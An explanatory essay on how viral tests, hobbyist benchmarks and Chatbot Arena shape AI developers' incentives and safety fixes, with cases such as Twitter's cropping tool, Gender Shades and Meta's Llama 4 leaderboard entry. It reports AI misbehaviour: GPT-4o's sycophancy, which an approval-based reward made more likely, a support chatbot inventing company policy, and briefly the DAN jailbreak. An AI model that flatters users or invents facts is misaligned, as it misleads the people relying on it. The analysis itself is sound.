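# How informal public testing of AI models affects developers' incentives and safety practices

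## What an informal public test is and how its result reaches a developer

Informal public testing of AI models means trying out released models with one's own methods and sharing the results. Users, hobbyists, journalists and campaigners all do it. Some results reach a large audience within hours, and developers (the companies that train and release the models) sometimes change a model soon afterwards. People disagree about whether these changes make models safer or only make them look better on the tests that people share.

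In a formal evaluation, a developer, institute or auditor follows a written protocol, repeats the runs and states how they are scored. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit of seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, put each question to each system five times, every time in a fresh chat, and checked whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. People who post screenshots don't take these steps. Some tests have features of both kinds, however. Some hobbyists publish code with fixed scoring rules, and OpenAI's experts simply talk to each new model before launch, which the company calls "vibe checks".

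Users also call informal testing "vibe-testing". In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about it and found that 82% had judged models on their own prompts. About 86% had used a model that felt very different from what its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, had suggested. Nearly all the volunteers were technical people who answered a call on social media, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary users. In an experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite coding problems to suit particular kinds of user, and other models judged the answers from that user's standpoint. When GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o were compared with a beginner as the user, one model's win rate rose from 9% on the original problems to 94% on the rewritten ones. With neutral rewrites, it was 8%. A tester's choice of prompts can therefore decide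 which model wins. This is fine when testers are choosing a tool for themselves, but it makes the result harder for others to interpret.

### The main kinds

The simplest informal test is a single screenshot or clip. In September 2026, a content creator who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three instead of four and repeated that answer despite repeated objections. Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the clip went viral.

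Other testers give every new model the same prompt and build up a series of answers. The programmer Simon Willison, for example, asks each one to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. A hobbyist benchmark has many prompts, automatic scoring and published code that anyone can rerun. One example is Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, which measures how far chatbots encourage delusional thinking. On voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors see two answers to their own question and pick the better one. Newspapers and campaign groups run small investigations. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. More than one repeated the misinformation, both before and after the charity had published about it.

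### How developers set a chatbot's behaviour

A chatbot begins as a base model, which a developer trains on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The base model does not yet have a settled character. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with questions about other capitals, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

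Post-training, the later stage of training, turns the base model into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's process. OpenAI first trains the model on example answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely. A reward signal is a score for some quality, such as correctness, safety or whether users like the answer. The choice and weighting of signals shape the model's behaviour.

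Besides training the model, the developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company uses one in all its Claude apps and updates it periodically, but the updates do not apply to the API. The API is the programming interface that software, including most automated tests, uses to reach a model without the consumer app. If Anthropic corrects a fault by editing the system prompt, people who retry a famous test question in the app will see the correction, but a hobbyist whose benchmark runs through the API will not.

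Results from the API and the app differ, but the size and direction of the difference vary. Wang and colleagues found accuracy 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Adding publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests did not reliably close the gap. Since developers do not disclose which version of a model answers in the app, some of the difference may come from comparing slightly different models. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, graded 56 long conversations in which a simulated user voiced conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and ran the other way. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of answers to health questions, several differences between API and app also reversed when the GPT model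 changed. A tester who uses only the API or only the app therefore cannot estimate the other's results by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

Answers also vary from one run to the next. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then draws one, a step called sampling, so the same question can lead to different replies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that replies through an API can differ even at the setting that always takes the most probable word. Suppose a fault appears once in a thousand runs and 5,000 people try the prompt. The chance that at least one of them sees it is 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or over 99%, and that person's screenshot is the one that gets shared. A single retest, though, will miss a fault that appears in one run out of five 80% of the time, even if nobody has fixed it.

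### What changes in hours and what takes months

The best-documented quick repair followed an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Developers can also limit how people use a product. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave testers hostile replies in early 2023, the company capped the number of consecutive questions on one topic, as WGBH (2023) reported.

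None of these measures retrains the model, so a fault that comes from training can outlast them. From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that staff examined. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to answers without it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. But GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause, and the model had the same habit. Staff added an instruction against it to Codex, the company's coding agent.

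A temporary instruction of this sort may disappear once a later model no longer needs it. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noticed that Anthropic had dropped a line telling Claude to avoid words such as "genuinely", presumably because the new model had lost the habit. A developer can also change a model's instructions long after release. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points to Anthropic's archive, which lists system prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 from both October 2025 and January 2026. Most developers publish no such archive. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed, so outsiders who see an improvement often cannot tell what changed or when.

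### Routes from a public result to a decision

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines how ordinary users found faults in earlier systems, including Twitter's photo-cropping tool and Yelp's review filter. It describes four phases: someone notices a problem, others hear about it, people form guesses and test them together, and ideally a remedy follows. Some efforts stop early. A remedy depends largely on people inside the company, who can learn of a public result in several ways.

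Public embarrassment is probably the fastest way for a result to reach a developer. In 2026 Google's AI search treated the word "disregard" as a command instead of defining it, and screenshots spread across social networks within hours, according to The Logical Indian. OpenAI faced similar embarrassment when Wired reported on an odd instruction about goblins in Codex. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* describes how the company then published its explanation. OpenAI had retired the personality involved a month before the Wired report, so the embarrassment led to disclosure but had little to do with the repair. Earlier, quieter complaints from users that a model seemed overfamiliar had prompted the company's first investigation.

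Customers may cancel their subscriptions when an AI system fails publicly. CX Today's *Snapchat AI Spill Shows Why Chatbots Aren’t Ready to Run Customer Support* describes how the support chatbot for Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, invented a company policy. Several Reddit users announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions, and the story had gone viral by the time Anysphere responded three hours later. The fault was in a customer-service deployment, but a model developer can lose subscribers in the same way.

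Developers' staff read the same posts as everyone else. Landymore describes an OpenAI employee who told Husk in a public reply that voice mode still ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but had not done so. Husk asked why a user's objections would not trigger the handover, and the employee conceded the point. Staff concerns do not always change a company's decision without outside evidence. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because its measurements and a small user trial looked good. Two days of wide use led the company to reverse that decision. OpenAI's account mentions user feedback among other signals but does not separate out public posts, so it does not show how much they contributed.

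When journalists ask about a test result, the company has to take a position. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Fortune (2024) reported that a Google spokesperson said such examples came from very uncommon queries. Screenshots can't refute that claim because they don't show how common the queries are, but Google holds data that could.

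Lawsuits and regulators are slower. Kirgis and colleagues mention multiple lawsuits after reports that chatbots had reinforced users' delusions, and they cite legal filings that use OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 as evidence of inadequate testing. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known faults at release.) Such suits arise from harm to users rather than from tests, but they make a fault that the public already knows about more expensive for the developer. Regulators could also change what outsiders can test. *Challenges of Auditing* urges them to require an API that gives researchers the same product that consumers of health chatbots use.

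### Three possible responses

A developer can respond to a test result with a general fix, which corrects the tested case and also improves similar cases that nobody tested. Outsiders then see better answers to rewordings of the famous prompt and to related tasks. OpenAI attempted this when it removed the goblin reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, because its investigation had also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

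A narrow fix corrects the tested case but leaves similar untested cases unfixed. The early fixes for "DAN", a December 2022 prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character without rules, were narrow in this way. Understanding AI describes how OpenAI patched one such trick and users found another, with at least 13 versions of DAN over the following year. Often it is less clear whether a fix was narrow. In February 2024 a Reddit user found that a question about the name "SupremacyAGI" made Microsoft's Copilot demand worship. Microsoft patched the problem within days, and the same question now gets an ordinary answer, but either a narrow fix or a general one would produce that result. Telling them apart requires a variant test, which compares the famous item with close variants of it, using enough runs of each to rule out luck.

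The developer may also change only what people see, leaving the model's underlying tendency in place. Signs of this are refusals, stock replies and missing features, with the old fault still present when a tester reaches the model another way. Willison gives a possible example. Forcing a one-word answer to a controversial question is a popular way to produce damaging screenshots, and Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 let the model decline the short form and reply at more length. The model may still have whatever leaning the single word would have revealed. But a longer answer to a contested question is often better, and outsiders cannot tell from the change why the developer made it. Microsoft's cap on Bing chats is even harder to classify, because it hid the fault and also kept users out of the long conversations in which the fault tended to appear.

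How quickly a developer fixes a problem doesn't reliably indicate whether the fix is broad or narrow. A developer can add one sentence to a system prompt and affect millions of conversations, or spend months training a model on a single well-known question.

### Four views and three questions

Defenders of public testing say it exposes real faults that developers' own evaluations missed, and that publicity gets them fixed. Sceptics reply that developers learn to pass the test, in line with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people gain by scoring well on it. Others object to viral tests themselves. They argue that a shared failure misleads the public about how common the failure is, and that developers who publish the most about their models' faults attract the most blame. A fourth view is that testing will do lasting good only if an independent body runs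 a permanent public rating scheme, testing every product under a published protocol that is revised periodically, as happened with cars.

These views differ on three factual questions. When products are tested publicly, do their makers improve them beyond what the test measures? Do fixes to AI models also work on prompts other than the one that went viral? And do developers keep up any new safety practices after public attention moves on?

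## The view that public tests make developers fix real faults

Defenders of public testing argue that it exposes faults that buyers and developers may miss. Someone choosing a chatbot can judge within minutes whether it writes well, but cannot easily learn how it would answer a person in crisis. The developer knows more, but its staff test mainly for faults they have already thought of. Users try things that nobody at the company planned for, and some publish what goes wrong. Other buyers then learn about faults they could not have found alone, which gives the developer a commercial reason to fix them.

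### What buyers cannot see

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews decades of economic research on when sellers tell buyers the truth about quality. In the best-known model, which dates to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, every seller except the worst does so voluntarily. Suppose five developers know that their models would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a trustworthy safety test. Buyers know the five scores but not which model has which, so they will pay only what a model with the average score, 50, is worth. The developer with 90 gains by publishing its score. Buyers then know that the other four average 40, so the developer with 70 publishes too. This process, which economists call "unraveling", continues until only the worst developer hasn't published, and buyers can infer its score.

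If AI companies behaved like this, outsiders would have little need to test anything. But the model depends on strong assumptions, including that publishing costs nothing. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, publishing costs c, and every seller below quality t stays silent, then buyers value a silent seller's product at t/2. A seller at t gains t/2 from publishing, before subtracting the cost, so it breaks even when t = 2c. If c is 0.1, the worst fifth of sellers stay silent.

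Sellers must also know their own quality. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers have no results to publish, a seller with bad results can withhold them and appear to have none. The assumption that sellers know their own quality is particularly weak for AI models. When OpenAI launched its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, its launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy, so it had no bad score to hide. Buyers must also treat silence as a bad sign. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin gave some participants private information and let them choose whether to share it. These participants shared good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback.

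When outsiders test a product, the seller no longer decides whether buyers hear about a fault. Developers' own audits are a poor substitute, because companies rarely share the results and outsiders do not regard them as independent, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* Still, this reasoning supports systematic testing better than viral posts. Dranove and Jin define disclosure as measuring a substantial share of the products on a market in the same way, which they distinguish from people swapping unedited opinions. A viral screenshot is closer to the latter. They also list reasons to distrust consumer ratings: raters use different and shifting criteria, the most disgruntled probably speak up most, and nobody can check that a reviewer used the product.

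A well-known piece of evidence that published ratings make sellers improve is disputed. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to changes in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the hospital figures in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and concluded that the estimated 20% fall in hospitalisations does not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades came in, and the same apparent benefit showed up in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall is pronounced compared with central and northern California,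 but they found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. Restaurants therefore seem to have improved on the inspections that determined their grades, but the effect on customers' health remains uncertain.

### Why users find faults that company tests miss

The argument that public testing uncovers faults rests less on economics than on the variety of people who use a product. Shen and colleagues call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when users detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. They point out that professional testers may lack the background to recognise a fault, or may never put the system in the situation that produces it. One product team spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software, but learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. A computer engineer noticed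 that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into English congratulations when they were addressed to people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. A tester who doesn't read Persian would be unlikely to try this.

How much a public example proves depends on the fault. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as gorillas, one example was enough to justify a remedy, because users felt the app should never do this. Shen and colleagues call such cases instance-based. Other complaints are comparison-based, which means they are about a pattern. The researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw advertisements suggesting she had an arrest record. To find out whether the advertisements discriminated by race, she had to search for many names and compare the results statistically. Someone who posts one biased answer from a chatbot is often claiming a pattern, which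 a single example can't establish.

The fifteen cases that Shen and colleagues discuss cannot show how often public testing works, because the researchers began with well-known examples and found others by searching news and social media. They would have missed faults that users noticed but nobody publicised. The amount of publicity also did not match the strength of the evidence. Business owners accused Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. Nearly 700 lawsuits and wide publicity followed, but nobody proved the bias. Users of Booking.com showed that a hotel with the lowest mark in every category still received 2.5 out of 10. Few people heard about it, although the company later lowered the minimum to 1. Some fixes also did not last. Google announced in 2020 that it had fixed translations that assigned "he" or "she" by stereotype, but in 2021 users found the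 problem again in other languages.

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well a crowd judges which faults matter. They had AI agents play people of different races, genders and political views, and collected everyday situations in which the agents' choices differed by group. They then showed 500 American adults pairs of these cases and asked which one needed review more urgently. Individuals agreed on repeated pairs 52.9% of the time, barely more than the roughly 50% expected by chance. But when the researchers pooled the answers, 70 of the 306 cases ranked clearly above or below the average priority, compared with about 17 when they shuffled the choices.

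The participants noticed things that the size of a disparity does not capture, such as whether every agent in a group had acted alike. They also sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another thought it was realistic. Since the researchers had already found the faults, the experiment measured only which ones people considered important. A crowd that is good at discovering faults could still overlook those that match its own prejudices.

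### Twitter's image-cropping tool

Twitter's cropping tool shows how a public test can lead to a repair even when many of the individual posts prove little. From 2018, Twitter centred image previews on the point where a model predicted people would look first. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff had tested the model before launch and found no racial or gender bias. For each pair of groups, such as white and Black people, they ran 200 trials in which they put a face from each group in one image and recorded which one the model favoured.

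In September 2020 the researcher Colin Madland posted a screenshot of himself next to a Black colleague, and the preview showed only Madland. He flipped the image and got the same result. Thousands of users joined the discussion. One placed Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell at whichever end he appeared. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, the tester swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

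These posts could not establish a pattern, as one user pointed out at the time. Another user ran 92 trials with a standard set of faces, but in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) considered that too few to settle the matter. The three, who worked at Twitter, ran a larger test. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports a 4% departure from parity in favour of white people over Black people, and 7% in favour of white women over Black women. At parity, the algorithm would choose each face half the time. If 4% means that it chose white faces 54 times in 100, a test with 200 trials would have about a one in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

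The users were right that there was a racial disparity, which Twitter's original test was too small to detect reliably, but the disparity was much smaller than the shared examples suggested. They were less accurate about gender. Some had posted images in which the tool chose men over women, but overall it favoured women by 8%. Others complained that it focused on women's chests or legs. Twitter cleared the tool of this fault after checking 100 images of men and 100 of women, in which about three crops per hundred missed the head and landed on details such as the number on a sports shirt. A later independent study, *Auditing Saliency Cropping Algorithms*, used different pictures and confirmed the fault, finding it common in full-length photographs of single women in front of backdrops covered in logos.

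Yee and colleagues recommended replacing automatic cropping with something that gave users more control. In 2021 Twitter began to show photographs of standard proportions in full, rather than trying to correct the model's bias. This helped even with pictures that nobody had tested, because a preview of the whole photograph leaves no one out.

Some evidence suggests that publicity led the company to act. In January 2019 a user pointed out that a preview cut off the heads of two women and kept those of two men. Few people responded, and the complaint had little effect. Shen and colleagues note that the people who began the 2019 and 2020 discussions had comparably large followings, and both complaints concerned the same tool. But the 2020 complaint came during the Black Lives Matter protests, when the company may have been readier to act on a complaint about race.

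### GPT-4o in April 2025

Users helped expose the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but user approval had also helped cause it. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

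An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and approval 0.1, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.63. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes such replies more common. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

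OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about the update, but the company launched it because automated evaluations and an A/B test looked good. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those for the old one. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but research on related problems had not yet become part of the launch process. The uneasy testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style.

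The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A model trained to win approval would be expected to do well on such a test. A person who receives an agreeable answer may well press thumbs-up, but someone who sees the model praise a stranger's bad idea has less reason to be pleased. Users who compare such answers in public can also see that the model flatters everybody.

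The updated GPT‑4o flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked everyone who had spoken up.

Public complaints probably influenced the decision, but OpenAI's account does not show how much. Its staff may also have noticed something in the behaviour of 500 million weekly users that the small trial had not revealed. The complaints may also have led OpenAI to disclose more. Willison had criticised its first explanation as thin before it published a much fuller one on May 2, although the company does not say that his criticism prompted it.

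In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B results look good. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Defenders of public testing can argue that these commitments go beyond repairing one bad version, because they apply to future models and to faults other than flattery. However, the commitments help only if OpenAI keeps them, and users do not always press for the less sycophantic model. In August 2025, for example, users campaigned to restore GPT-4o.

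### What happened to companies that an audit named

The Twitter and OpenAI cases lack a comparison with a similar company that escaped public criticism. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tried to supply one in *Actionable Auditing*, a study of the aftermath of *Gender Shades*, the audit of facial-analysis software that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. The audit grew out of Buolamwini's everyday discovery that such software failed to detect her face unless she wore a white mask, but it was much more formal than a viral test. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of members of parliament with a fairly even mix of men and women and of lighter and darker skin. They then had products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, which makes Face++, classify each face as male or female.

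The researchers sent the companies the results privately in December 2017, and the press named the companies in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error had also fallen, by 5.72 to 8.3 points, so the gains for darker-skinned women had not made the products less accurate overall. Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.50%. The table gives the difference in error rate between each product's worst-classified and best-classified groups.

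| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.50 |

The comparison suggests that being named made a difference, but it was not a randomized experiment. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and still had a large gap. Without earlier scores for these two companies, we can't tell whether they had improved, stayed the same or got worse. Amazon could have reduced its error as much as IBM did but started with a higher error rate.

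Other evidence that the audit influenced the three named companies is stronger than the comparison with the other two. Their largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group in which the audit had found the most errors, and Microsoft and IBM both cited *Gender Shades* when announcing their updates. It is harder to tell how much publicity mattered. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and two weeks after the press coverage began, so it had probably started work before the public heard about the results. It may have done so because the researchers were about to publish, or because the results persuaded its staff.

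Both rounds used the same photographs, so the companies may have improved their software only for this test rather than in general. The researchers did not release the photographs between the audits, so probably no one trained on the exact set. But their paper contained enough information to rebuild the set, and IBM tested its software on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. A company can report a much better result on nearly the same test by changing how it scores the answers.

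A later study by the US standards institute NIST, in 2019, examined 189 algorithms, mostly on the different task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In one-to-one matching, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm, and African American women often had the highest rates. Large disparities therefore remained across the industry in a task that matters more to someone whom the police might wrongly identify. This is consistent with the gains that Raji and Buolamwini measured, since NIST tested many other companies' products and did not repeat the gender test.

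## The view that developers learn to pass the test

Sceptics of public testing accept that developers respond to it, but they expect Goodhart's law to apply. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in the 1970s that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He was thinking of central banks, which had tried to steer the economy by the money supply and found that its link with spending then weakened. Something similar can happen with a trick question for chatbots. At first, testers can learn from a right answer how the model handles similar questions. Once the question is famous, the model may get it right only because the developer trained it on that question.

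### When only some of the work earns a reward

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured tasks, the worker takes time away from the others, and the employer can end up worse off. One of their examples was a teacher who spends less time encouraging curiosity because the teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. When important work goes unmeasured, a fixed salary can be better than a bonus.

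To apply this to AI, suppose a developer has 100 weeks of staff time for safety. Spending x weeks on behaviour that the public tests adds √x points of safety, and spending the other 100 − x weeks on behaviour that nobody tests adds 2√(100 − x). The square roots mean that each extra week adds less than the one before, and the 2 means that more of the possible harm lies in untested behaviour. The developer values each untested point at 1, because its staff care about safety and it fears lawsuits. It values each tested point at r, the strength of the public reward. It therefore chooses x to maximise r√x + 2√(100 − x), which gives x/(100 − x) = r²/4.

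| Public reward (r) | Weeks on tested behaviour | Tested safety | Untested safety | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 4 | 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

A modest reward helps because without it the developer would neglect the tested behaviour altogether. But once r exceeds 1, a stronger reward lowers the total, and above about 2.7 the model is less safe than it would be with no public testing. People who look only at the tested behaviour see it improve steadily as r rises.

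The result depends on the developer having a fixed 100 weeks for safety work. Public pressure could also lead it to hire more safety staff, and at r = 4 it would need 125 weeks to get back to 20 points and about 156 to reach 22.4. The example also assumes that work on tested behaviour doesn't improve untested behaviour, but a general fix improves both. An employer can reduce a bonus that turns out to do harm, but nobody sets the level of public attention.

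In the cases discussed so far, the developer has at least made the tested behaviour safer. But a developer might instead raise its score without improving the product. Some carmakers did this by strengthening only the side of a car that a crash test hit, and Volkswagen did it with software that recognised emissions tests. For AI models, some of the best evidence about this comes from Chatbot Arena.

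### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models or declare a tie. The site can't rank models just by the share of votes they win, because a model that met weak opponents would rank too high.

Instead it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used in sport. Each model i has a strength π<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that it beats model j is π<sub>i</sub>/(π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>). A model with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three votes out of four. The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 means winning about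 53%. Two models can be compared without meeting if they have opponents in common. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method needs an unbiased sample of votes for each model, reasonably stable kinds of prompt, and enough matches to link all the models.

The votes also reflect taste. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison noted that answers with bulleted lists, or of a particular length, tend to do better. The site offers a "style control" setting, which estimates how much length and formatting contribute to a model's wins and adjusts for them. Developers have strong reasons to please the voters because, by Willison's account, billions of dollars of investment depended on the scores.

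### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers soon noticed that the version on the site differed from the one Meta had released. Meta had optimised this "experimental" version for conversation. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled this one as experimental, but readers had no indication that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

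The site then published more than 2,000 of the customised version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control on, the customised version dropped from second to fifth. The released version came 32nd when the site tested it.

The fall of 30 places sounds worse than it was, because many models had almost the same score. The Decoder also points out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a reason to doubt the list as a guide to quality. *Llama 4 Maverick*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, records that the released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models on Epoch's capabilities index when it came out. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable.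 Still, Maverick seems to have been a respectable model, and Meta made it look like one of the very best by entering a version that suited the voters.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He attributed complaints about the released model's uneven quality to services still adjusting their set-ups. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to voters, and announced that it was changing its rules. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's account of the interview,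 *'Results Were Fudged'*.

Defenders of public testing can also cite this case. People using the released model found the discrepancy within days, and the site corrected the ranking within a week or so. The correction was easy because the two versions plainly differed. If Meta had released the conversational version, the high rank would have stood, and it would have been much harder to tell whether voters had chosen a better model or just a chattier one.

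### Choosing the best of 27

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested many versions before settling on one. They analysed about two million contests held between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 contests themselves and traced unnamed models to their makers. In March 2025 Meta had 27 private versions on the main site and 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. The site published a score only for the version that a developer released. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study because they thought the site was showing Cohere's model too rarely.

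Testing many versions raises the best score even when none of them is better than the others. Suppose every version deserves a score of 1300, and each measured score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single test is right on average. The highest of N tests is expected to exceed 1300 by 10 × m<sub>N</sub>, where m<sub>N</sub> is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

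m<sub>N</sub> = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)<sup>N−1</sup> dx

Here φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a draw below x. The value is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The best of ten versions therefore appears about 15 points better than it is, and the best of 27 about 20 points better.

An error of 10 points is realistic. Between evenly matched models, ignoring ties, the standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes, so it takes about 1,200 votes to reach 10. A 20-point gain means only three extra wins per hundred votes, but it can change a model's rank when many scores are close. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

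LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than the expected statistical error. This is correct, but a developer who can test several models in private and publish only the highest-scoring one benefits from that error.

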